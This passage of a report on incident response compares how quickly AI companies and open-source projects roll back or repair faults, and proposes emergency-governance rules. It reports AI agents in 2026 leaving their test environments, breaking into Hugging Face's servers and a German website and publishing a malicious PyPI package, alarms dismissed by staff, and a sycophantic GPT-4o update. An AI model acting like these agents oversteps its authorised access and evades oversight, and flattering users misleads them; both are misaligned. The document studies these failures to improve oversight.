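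Anthropic said the difference arose because companies can repair their own code directly, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. This is plausible, because some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. But Anthropic sells the product and did not say how many flaws the companies had found or how serious they were. Many of the open-source projects were also still early in their 90 days. The maintainers complained that they had too few people, which faster decisions would not have solved.

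### Reversing an update to a hosted AI model

A hosted AI model runs on its operator's servers, so a repair reaches every user at once, as on Wikipedia.

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, reinforced their anger and doubts, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had reached everyone by 25 April and that staff were sure of the problem by Sunday 27 April. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to lessen the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

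Before the release, some of the experts who tried the update told OpenAI that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the automatic tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version. It later admitted that this decision was wrong. However, the testers had been more worried about tone and style than about flattery, and OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have confirmed their doubts.

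xAI reacted within hours to a more obvious failure. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to its chatbot Grok brought some old instructions back into use. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and praise for Hitler on the social network X. xAI said its staff noticed the next morning and that the update was live for 16 hours before they paused the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). That puts the pause at about 3 p.m. If "morning" means between 6 a.m. and noon, xAI took 7 to 13 hours to notice the problem and another 3 to 9 to act.

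In a statement that evening, xAI credited the millions of people on X with helping it identify problems quickly (Bloomberg Government, *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts*, 2025). OpenAI may have needed days partly because ChatGPT conversations are private, while anyone could read Grok's posts. The count of 16 hours for xAI may also start too late, because Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that the company had changed Grok's instructions over the previous weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

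Anthropic took much longer to reverse a less serious change in 2026. On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming agent, because the agent could appear frozen while the model was thinking (InfoQ, 2026). Internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, according to The Decoder, but users soon complained that the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. By then it had introduced a second fault, and a third followed on 16 April.

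Anthropic had begun to investigate complaints in early March. At first it could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. Nobody was in danger, so the company had less reason to hurry than OpenAI or xAI. Anthropic had also lowered the default on purpose, so it spent part of the 34 days deciding that slower answers were better after all.

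| Change | Time to notice | Time to act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About 3 days | About 2 days | About 5 days |
| Grok update, July 2025 | 7–13 hours | 3–9 hours | 16 hours |
| Claude Code default, March 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | 34 days |
| Claude Code memory fault, March 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | 15 days |
| Claude Code instruction, April 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | 4 days |

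These times come from companies' explanations of failures that their customers had already seen. The table omits faults that staff corrected within minutes and faults that nobody has noticed yet, so it cannot show how fast companies usually respond.

A company can also notice a problem but reverse only part of it. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok's new image tools to make about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including an estimated 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos*. That is more than 270,000 images a day. On 9 January xAI limited the tools to paying subscribers (Nolan, 2026). Five days later, according to DW, X announced that it had stopped all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

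xAI could presumably have switched the tools off for everyone on 9 January, since it controlled the servers. Its reasons for not doing so are unclear, but the first restriction kept the tools available to the customers who paid for them.

### How long companies took to notice what their agents had done

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic found that AI agents had left the environments where the companies or their partners were testing them and broken into other organisations' systems. The table gives the main dates.

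| Tests | First known event | Noticed | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face break-in) | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic and a testing partner | April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| UK AI Security Institute | 25 July at the earliest | 28 July | 4 August |
| OpenAI (German website) | May | Unclear | 4 September |

The nine days for Hugging Face leave out several earlier warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. The people who handled the problem in July did not know how significant this was. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, made repairs and restarted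 the tests. The agents resumed their unauthorised activity on 8 July and were running code on Hugging Face's servers three days later.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The intruder was apparently the one its staff had investigated with the open-weight model GLM 5.2. OpenAI received another alarm on 19 July and began to stop the tests that day. It connected the agents to the break-in on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, but by then more than seven weeks had passed since its own staff saw the first signs.

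On 27 June, the staff on call considered the alarm and quickly decided to do nothing. Anyscale had similarly considered the report about Ray and left the software unchanged. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

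Anthropic began to look for similar incidents only after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic started its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. On 27 July it informed its partner and the organisations it could reach, and it published its findings on 30 July. The earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for at least 12 weeks.

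In one of the three incidents, a Claude model published a malicious package on PyPI, and PyPI's automatic checks removed it after about an hour. PyPI belongs to a nonprofit with far less money than Anthropic, but it was already checking new packages. Once Anthropic looked, it acted within a day, so it could probably have ended the earliest incidents in April if it had been watching the tests as they ran.

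The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, noticed a problem faster. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute began a test on 25 July, detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. On 3 August it told OpenAI that an OpenAI model was among those involved, and OpenAI published this the next day. The institute may have been especially alert because OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face incident less than a week before.

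Company secrecy can delay public knowledge of an incident. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that thousands of OpenAI agents had allegedly taken control of a German website in May. The incident became public on 4 September, at least 96 days later. OpenAI had sent the European Commission a report, but it is unclear when. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in early December the Commission was assessing replies from both companies and could open formal investigations that month. Possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales give companies a reason to watch their agents more closely, but may also make them more cautious about what they publish.

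### What a chain of command speeds up

Managers have a clear advantage when every option is bad, as with PHP's memory flaw, because they can choose one and order people to carry it out. OpenAI used this power after the Hugging Face incident, when it paused some of its model training and moved staff to security work, at considerable cost. A volunteer community could agree to stop training its own models, but it could not order its members to do different work.

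Central control is less of an advantage for simple reversals. Debian's security team, acting on authority it already had, restored an older version of xz on the day of the warning, which was faster than OpenAI's return to the old GPT-4o. OpenAI has since given its staff similar authority in advance. When they receive one of the most serious alarms about a model, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Advance authority helps even in a hierarchy, because the person who sees the problem may not otherwise know whether they are allowed to stop the work.

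A chain of command also works only if the information reaches the person in charge. At OpenAI, one team's observations in May did not guide the people responding in July. The kernel developers' knowledge of Copy Fail also did not reach the distributions. An open project at least lets outsiders look for what its leaders have missed, but outsiders may miss it too, as they did with Copy Fail.

Requiring consensus might have helped before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update. Under a rule like BigScience's, which let experts hold up a decision, testers who had doubts could have delayed it, and users would have lost little by keeping the old version for a few more weeks. The testers might instead have accepted the good test results and withdrawn their objections. But at OpenAI they could only advise, and the company gave more weight to the users who liked the update.

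### Hosting and command are separate advantages

ChatGPT and Wikipedia each run on one operator's servers, but volunteers make most of the decisions on Wikipedia. The table shows who controls the servers separately from who makes the decisions.

| | Users depend on one operator's servers | Users have their own copies |
|---|---|---|
| **A company decides** | ChatGPT: restoring the old model took about a day | Stable Diffusion 1.5: Runway deleted its page, but copies remained |
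| **A community decides or delegates** | Wikipedia: an editor can restore a page in seconds | Linux: distributions and users still have to install the fix |

The responses in the right-hand column are slower in both rows because a company has no more power over existing copies than a group of volunteers would.

A community could host its own model and give a few trusted people, like Wikipedia's stewards, the power to restore an earlier version. It would need money for computers and someone available at all hours, a role the Wikimedia Foundation's paid staff partly fill for Wikipedia. It would also have to keep the weights private, because otherwise anyone could keep running the version it had withdrawn. That would be a large sacrifice for volunteers who joined to make an open model.

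After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was able to quarantine the weights of the model mainly responsible because the model was for internal use only. OpenAI expects that other developers' models, including open ones, will soon have comparable abilities. If an open model behaved the same way, its makers could stop their own tests, but everyone else with a copy would have to decide separately whether to stop.

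## Rules that would shorten the delay

A community can decide in advance who may act in an emergency, how long a discussion may last and who is on duty when a warning arrives. No such rule can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Nobody seems to have compared these rules in a controlled study, so the case for each rests on how it worked in particular incidents and on reasoning about its drawbacks.

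### Emergency authority with a later review

The simplest way to shorten the delay is to let a few named people act immediately and have others review the decision afterwards, as Wikipedia does with stolen administrator accounts and Debian does with its leader's urgent decisions.

Emergency measures taken before review will sometimes be wrong, and they can become permanent if nobody reviews them. A community can prevent this by making each measure expire after a few days unless others confirm it. Expiry works for a pause or a block, but not for a published fix, because people will already have installed it.

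The community must also choose how many people have to agree. Suppose it elects eight emergency officers, and each answers an alarm within an hour with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance that at least *k* of them answer is

**P(at least k) = the sum, for i from k to 8, of C(8, i) × 0.3^i × 0.7^(8−i)**

where C(8, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* officers out of eight. If one officer may act alone, this simplifies to 1 − 0.7^8. If two must agree, it is 1 − 0.7^8 − 8 × 0.3 × 0.7^7, and for unanimity it is 0.3^8.

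The same formula gives the risk of a false alarm. Suppose all eight officers look at a harmless event, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly calling for a shutdown. Replacing 0.3 with 0.01 and 0.7 with 0.99 gives the last column of the table.

| Officers who must agree | Chance that enough answer within an hour | Chance of a wrongful shutdown per harmless event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 74% | 0.3% |
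| 5 (a majority) | 6% | practically 0% |
| 8 (unanimity) | under 0.01% | practically 0% |

The middle column assumes that everyone who answers a real alarm agrees to act, so it is optimistic for the larger groups. Even with that assumption, a majority rule is nearly useless in the first hour, though it would work well for the review a week later. A two-person rule prevents more than 96% of the wrongful shutdowns but is too slow in about a quarter of real emergencies. With 12 harmless alarms a year, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown is 62% under one-person authority and 3% under the two-person rule. One-person authority is better if users would lose only a few hours in a shutdown, but the two-person rule is better if a hospital depends on the service.

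Real officers do not answer independently of one another. If they all live in neighbouring time zones, they sleep at the same time. Suppose each answers with probability 0.425 for 16 hours of the day and 0.05 for the other eight, which still averages 0.3. The chance that two answer within an hour, averaged over the whole day, then drops from 74% to 63%. At night it is only 6%, and an attacker who knows this will strike then.

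Errors can also coincide, because the same misleading evidence may fool every officer, especially if they rely on one monitoring tool or trust the same colleague. If that happens in 0.5% of harmless events, the wrongful shutdown rate from this cause alone is higher than the 0.3% that the formula gives for two officers. Choosing officers from different countries and employers helps with both problems, and each officer should check the evidence separately.

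### Deadlines and escalation

A deadline speeds up a decision only if everyone knows what will happen when it passes. The kernel developers release a finished fix when their deadline passes, and OpenAI's staff pause an activity if they cannot show by the deadline that a serious alarm is false.

Delay is usually harmless for a release but not for a withdrawal, so a community that cannot agree should postpone a disputed release and hide the files in a disputed withdrawal. A disputed repair has no safe default, but the team could adopt the option with the most support after two weeks if it has passed its tests.

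If a default takes effect at the deadline, anyone who prefers it can get it by prolonging the discussion until then. The community can limit this by requiring objectors to propose an alternative and by letting a neutral chair extend the deadline once.

When everyone agrees on a fix but nobody does the work, a community needs compulsory escalation, because deadlines on decisions do not help. The Copy Fail backports waited four weeks without any known objection, and LiteLLM's exposed key stayed active for months after the company had marked it for cancellation. Under compulsory escalation, each serious flaw gets a named owner and a review date. If the date passes without progress, the case automatically goes to someone who can assign more people or money. The PHP Foundation has promised something similar for fixes that stall over hard trade-offs.

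*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Handling Times in CPython* (Ruohonen, 2024) suggests that serious flaws do not automatically get fixed faster. It covers 93 vulnerabilities, mostly from before 2023, in CPython, the standard version of the Python language. Neither a flaw's severity nor the availability of code demonstrating it explained how long the developers took to fix it. The identity of the person who reported the flaw explained 91% of the variation, perhaps because some people write better reports.

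That 91% is much less impressive than it looks, because the statistical model had nearly as many variables as there were vulnerabilities. When Ruohonen grouped everyone who had reported only one flaw, the figure fell to 26%. Severe flaws may also be harder to repair, which could hide any priority they received. The result is only weak evidence that CPython's developers neglected urgent flaws, but it is a reason not to assume that urgent work will get priority on its own.

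If a project receives thousands of reports and escalates every late one, its leaders will soon ignore them all. Escalation also tells more people about a secret flaw. A project should therefore escalate only the most severe cases. For suspected flaws like PHP's in 2024, it should set a date to retest whether anyone can exploit them.

### Acting before a repair is ready

PHP's developers could leave the upload-progress flaw for a routine release partly because users already had a mitigation. A useful rule would require the security team to decide, within a day of confirming a serious flaw, whether it can safely publish a mitigation. Often it can't, because telling people which feature to switch off also shows attackers where to look. When it can't, the team can still write the instructions and have them ready to publish if the flaw leaks. It should test them on the main distributions, since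 the published commands for Copy Fail did nothing on some enterprise kernels.

Automatic action saves even more time because nobody has to notice the problem or make a decision. Wikipedia's bots and PyPI's quarantine work this way, and people can reverse wrong actions, though there may be many. Suppose a download site receives 10,000 files a day, of which 10 are malicious. If its scanner catches 90% of the malicious files but wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones, it will block 9 malicious files and about 100 harmless ones a day, so more than nine in ten blocks will be wrong.

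Automatically blocking files that a scanner flags may be worthwhile if a person can restore a harmless file within an hour or two. If restoring it takes a week, developers will press the site to weaken the scanner. Attackers can also abuse automatic blocking by sending false reports about a competitor's package, so sites should give more weight to trusted reporters, as PyPI does.

Automation is less suited to choosing fixes for software like PHP, because nobody can centrally reverse a change that breaks websites. PHP's security team leaves those decisions to people.

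### Paying people to be available

Paid on-call staff can shorten every stage that a project controls. The PHP Foundation said its funding made it possible for several people to work on PHP2Shell full time, and eventually through weekends and around the clock.

Keeping one person at a desk at all times takes at least five employees, because a week has 168 hours and a full-time job covers about 40. Having somebody on call at home, with a phone that will wake them, costs much less. If one of the eight officers in the earlier example is on call and answers within an hour 95% of the time, the chance that two officers answer within the hour rises from 74% to 91%. With two on call, it rises to 99%.

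Existing funding often ends too soon for this. In May 2026 the PHP Foundation received a grant from Alpha-Omega, a programme that funds open-source security. The Foundation said the money would pay for one full-time security engineer for six months. The engineer, Volker Dusch, was to act as a trusted go-between for researchers and maintainers in urgent cases and to plan how the work could continue after the grant. If he started on 18 May, when the Foundation announced the post, the six months ended four weeks after the October release.

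The same grant paid for Daniel Scherzer, but again only for the short term (Barron, 2026, *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*). Scherzer works on reported weaknesses that do not count as vulnerabilities but would otherwise take up the team's time. This work indirectly speeds up emergency responses by leaving the specialists with a shorter queue.

Funders have tended to prefer audits, which find new problems but do not provide anyone to solve them. *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), argues that funders should also pay for the expertise, testing, decisions and maintenance needed to resolve what the audits find. OpenSSF helps to manage the grant programme, so it has an interest in larger budgets. But the delay of about two years between the PHP audit and the PHP2Shell fix supports its argument.

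### Warning the distributors in advance

Giving distributors a fix before it is published shortens the shipping stage, but every extra recipient raises the risk of a leak. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the fix or publishing it early, the chance that at least one does so is 10% with 10 recipients and 63% with 100. PHP shared its fix with nearly 100 vendors.

A project can let others run the embargo. The developers of glibc, a basic library that most Linux programs use, did not want to set up a private system for security reports. In *Embargo handling through distributions*, glibc developer fw (2025) explained that most flaws do not need an embargo and that public discussion leads to a fix sooner. For the rare exceptions, the developers found security teams at a few distributions who would handle the embargo and notify the other distributions.

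The glibc developers thus relied on other organisations' existing paid staff. This arrangement also made somebody clearly responsible for telling the distributions, whereas nobody had that responsibility in the Copy Fail case. The drawback is that the chosen distributions learn of flaws before their competitors do. A project can reduce this unfairness by choosing at least two distributions and keeping the embargo to a few days.

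### A community that hosts a model and publishes its weights

Suppose a volunteer community runs a capable AI model on its own servers and plans to publish the weights later. It has eight elected officers from different countries and employers, and pays to have one always on call. It also elects a separate review panel. The table shows one way it could divide the decisions.

| Action | Who may take it | Time limit | What happens next |
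|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the hosted model, or restore an earlier version | The officer on call, alone | 1 hour after a credible report | The measure ends after 24 hours unless a second officer confirms it |
| Hide published weights from the download page | The officer on call, alone | 30 minutes after a credible report | The panel decides within 7 days whether to restore or delete them |
| Publish a warning | Any two officers | 24 hours after confirming the danger | The officers update it as they learn more |
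| Delay a planned release | Any officer or expert tester, alone | Any time before publication | The panel decides within 14 days, and the delay continues if it cannot agree |
| Publish the weights | The community, by a two-thirds vote after the panel's report | None | Nobody can undo it |

One officer may pause the service because a mistaken pause interrupts it for a day at most. With eight officers, a second will almost certainly answer within 24 hours, so if nobody confirms the pause, the others probably disagreed. Hiding the weights is more urgent because every download makes withdrawing them less effective. A warning needs two officers because they cannot take it back, and a careless one could teach people how to misuse the model.

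The rule for delaying a release deliberately favours caution, and a stubborn panel could abuse it to keep a harmless model private forever. The community therefore needs a way to overrule the panel, such as a two-thirds vote after three months. A three-month wait would have suited BigScience poorly, because it had its supercomputer for only a limited time, but a delay after training need not waste any computing time.

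The safest order is to host the model first and publish the weights only after it has been in use for some time. While the model is only hosted, the community can still switch it off for everyone. If a model has a serious hidden danger and each week of hosted use has a 20% chance of revealing it, the chance that someone has found it is 59% after four weeks (1 − 0.8^4) and 93% after twelve.

Hosted use will not reveal every danger, because users of the hosted version cannot remove the model's safeguards, while people who have the weights can. The community should therefore test a copy without safeguards before publishing the weights, because somebody will probably make one on the first day.

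The community should also agree beforehand on conditions for withdrawing a model. For example, it might withdraw a model if outside testers get it to help with a serious attack that the best available open models cannot help with. The conditions should state who judges the evidence and what happens if they are met, so that officers do not have to settle the community's values during an emergency. Hugging Face had no such rule for GPT-4chan and had to work out its position while people were downloading the model.

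The EU's code of practice for the most capable AI models contains a similar idea. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign the code describe in advance the levels of risk and the safeguards they will need at each level. They must confirm this framework at least two weeks before they put a model on the market.

Staged release is hard for volunteers, who have to pay for servers, protect the weights from theft and ask contributors to wait for a model they helped to make. The wait also protects nobody if another developer publishes an equally capable model first.

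### Hostile insiders and powerful funders

Emergency powers are attractive to attackers. The person who planted the xz backdoor spent years gaining the trust needed to publish releases, and someone equally patient could become an emergency officer. The best protection is to let officers stop services and releases but not publish releases themselves. A hostile officer with the powers in the table could interrupt the service or delay a model, but could not publish malicious files.

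A two-person rule adds protection only if the two are different people. The accounts that pressed xz's maintainer to accept help may not have belonged to different people. A community could require officers to have met other members in person, but this would exclude some good volunteers, and a determined government could still get around it. Officers also need a way to remove a colleague's access without using that colleague's systems, because an attacker may control an honest officer's account.

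Funders can distort decisions in less obvious ways. A company that sells services based on the model may want to avoid a pause, while a competitor may want to delay a release. PHP's security team has some independence because it runs separately from the Foundation, which pays some of the team's members. A sensible rule for the imagined community would allow no employer more than two of the eight officers and keep officers out of decisions that affect their employer's products.

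Depending on one funder can be dangerous even if that funder never interferes. The maintainer of libxml2, a library that programs use to read XML files, received about $11,000 in donations for the project, including $10,000 from Google to support his work in 2022. The paid maintenance ended when that money ran out. A community that relies on paid on-call staff should keep at least a year's wages in reserve, or it may lose its emergency response in a budget cut.

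### Hasty fixes

Rules that speed up repairs may make them worse. On 19 November 2026, PHP released patches for seven critical flaws. One patch completed an earlier fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Users who had updated promptly in October therefore remained partly exposed for another 29 days.

But haste was probably not the main cause, because the team had worked on the October fix for ten weeks and moved the release forward by only one day. A large change to old, complicated code can contain mistakes even when specialists take their time. Another month of testing would have left every user without any fix for another month.

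Some steps can be sped up more safely than others. A team can choose a design quickly and still test it thoroughly. It can also publish a mitigation on the first day, which takes some of the pressure off the programmers. For a hosted model, the quickest step is usually to restore an earlier version that people have already used for months, which is much less risky than writing something new.

### Volunteers who refuse deadlines

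These rules all assume that somebody is willing to follow them. On 8 May 2025 Nick Wellnhofer, then the maintainer of libxml2, announced that he would no longer honour embargoes or meet deadlines for security fixes. He was an unpaid volunteer and was spending several hours a week on security reports. Brockmeier (2025) reports in *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy* that a researcher at a security company had sent him three reports the day before the announcement. In one of them, the researcher asked for a CVE number and an expected patch date but did not offer a patch.

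Wellnhofer decided to treat security flaws like any other bug. He would make them public immediately, and maintainers would fix them when they had time. He thought that much of the secrecy around security flaws was "just theater" and that Apple, Google and Microsoft were using his work in products worth billions without helping to maintain it.

Michael Catanzaro, a contributor to the GNOME project, which hosts libxml2, worried that attackers would use the published flaws. He suggested other ways to reduce Wellnhofer's workload, but agreed that wealthy companies should supply maintainers. He said that if they did not, flaws would reach their disclosure deadlines and become public without a fix anyway.

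The new policy of publishing libxml2's flaws early was meant to attract help. *5 security issues disclosed in libxml2* (Coopersmith, 2025), which passed on the details of five flaws in June, explained that the policy would let people other than the maintainer contribute fixes. It is unclear how many did. Wellnhofer, the maintainer, had offered to train successors but said there were no candidates. Linuxiac's *Libxml2 Maintainer Steps Down* reports that he stepped down later that year, leaving the library "more or less unmaintained".

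He had already stopped maintaining a related library, libxslt. The forum thread *Security issues in libxslt* shows that researchers had reported two flaws with disclosure dates of 9 and 13 July 2025, and soon a third with a date of 9 August, but the project had no maintainer to fix them. A deadline can speed up a decision only if the project already has people to make it.

Mike Hoye proposed that projects publish "maintenance terms" with their code. His sample terms promise no response time or disclosure schedule, however urgent a problem seems. He wants to make it easier for volunteers to refuse when a large company demands immediate help.

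Openly promising nothing can make the response faster, because companies that depend on the project then know they must arrange their own repairs. If a project appears to promise a quick response and its only maintainer is on holiday, they may wait for a fix that nobody is writing. A community should therefore impose deadlines only on people who have agreed to them, preferably for pay. For everyone else, the default when a deadline passes should be a public warning and a request for help, with no penalty for the volunteer.

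### Legal deadlines

The EU's legal deadlines apply mainly to companies. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers products that contain software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The code of practice mentioned above sets separate deadlines for the most capable AI models. Each first-report deadline in the table starts when the manufacturer or developer becomes aware of the problem, or of its model's part in it.

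| Event | First report | Further reports | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber Resilience Act** | | | |
| Flaw that attackers are exploiting | 24 hours | 72 hours | 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available |
| Severe security incident | 24 hours | 72 hours | 1 month after the 72-hour report |
| **AI code of practice** | | | |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Every 4 weeks until resolved | 60 days after resolution |
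| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | Every 4 weeks until resolved | 60 days after resolution |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Every 4 weeks until resolved | 60 days after resolution |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Every 4 weeks until resolved | 60 days after resolution |

Article 14 of the Act, reproduced at cyberresilienceact.eu, also requires manufacturers to tell affected users about the problem and any steps users can take. Manufacturers that break the reporting rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide yearly sales, whichever is higher.

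The rules for open-source projects are lighter. According to the European Commission, the Act does not cover software that its makers earn no money from, or people who only contribute code to someone else's project. An unpaid maintainer like Wellnhofer would therefore probably have no duty to report anything. Companies that include the library in their products would have that duty.

"Open-source software stewards" fall between these groups. They are organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to free software meant for commercial use. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, they must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities. They must report exploited flaws only to the extent that they take part in developing the software, and severe incidents only if these affect systems they provide for its development. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU cybersecurity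 agency ENISA, states that stewards' reporting duties begin on 11 December 2027, more than a year after the manufacturers'.

Stewards cannot be fined. The original text exempted them only from the fines in paragraphs 3 to 9 of the article on penalties, but the fines for failing to report were in paragraph 2. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) extended the exemption to paragraph 2.

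These deadlines would have done little to shorten the longest delays at PHP. A manufacturer has to report a flaw only when it has reliable evidence of an attack, and the PHP team had none during the at least 588 days before the August report. The law can get attacks reported quickly, but it does not make a team choose between several bad fixes.

From December 2027, the Act also requires manufacturers to repair flaws in new products without delay and, where appropriate, to install security updates automatically unless the user opts out. Users often take weeks or months to install a fix, so automatic installation could shorten the exposure window far more than faster reporting.

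The AI code also leaves noticing incidents mostly to the developer. OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face break-in a day after linking the break-in to its agents, within the five-day limit. The seven weeks in which its staff had missed earlier signs would not have counted towards that limit, unless a regulator could show that the company already knew enough. But the code asks developers to track near misses and say who is responsible for each risk, which could help staff recognise such signs sooner.

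The code is voluntary, and its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to meet the underlying legal duties. The AI Act presumes that these duties apply to a model if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A volunteer community that trained such a model could not count on the lighter treatment that the Cyber Resilience Act gives stewards, because the two laws are separate.

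Such a community would need someone who can file a report in its name at any time, even on a holiday. ENISA's reporting system for the Cyber Resilience Act allows each manufacturer one main representative and up to 20 others, who can all create personal accounts in advance. The imagined community could register all eight of its officers in a similar way, so that a report would not have to wait until one particular volunteer was available.
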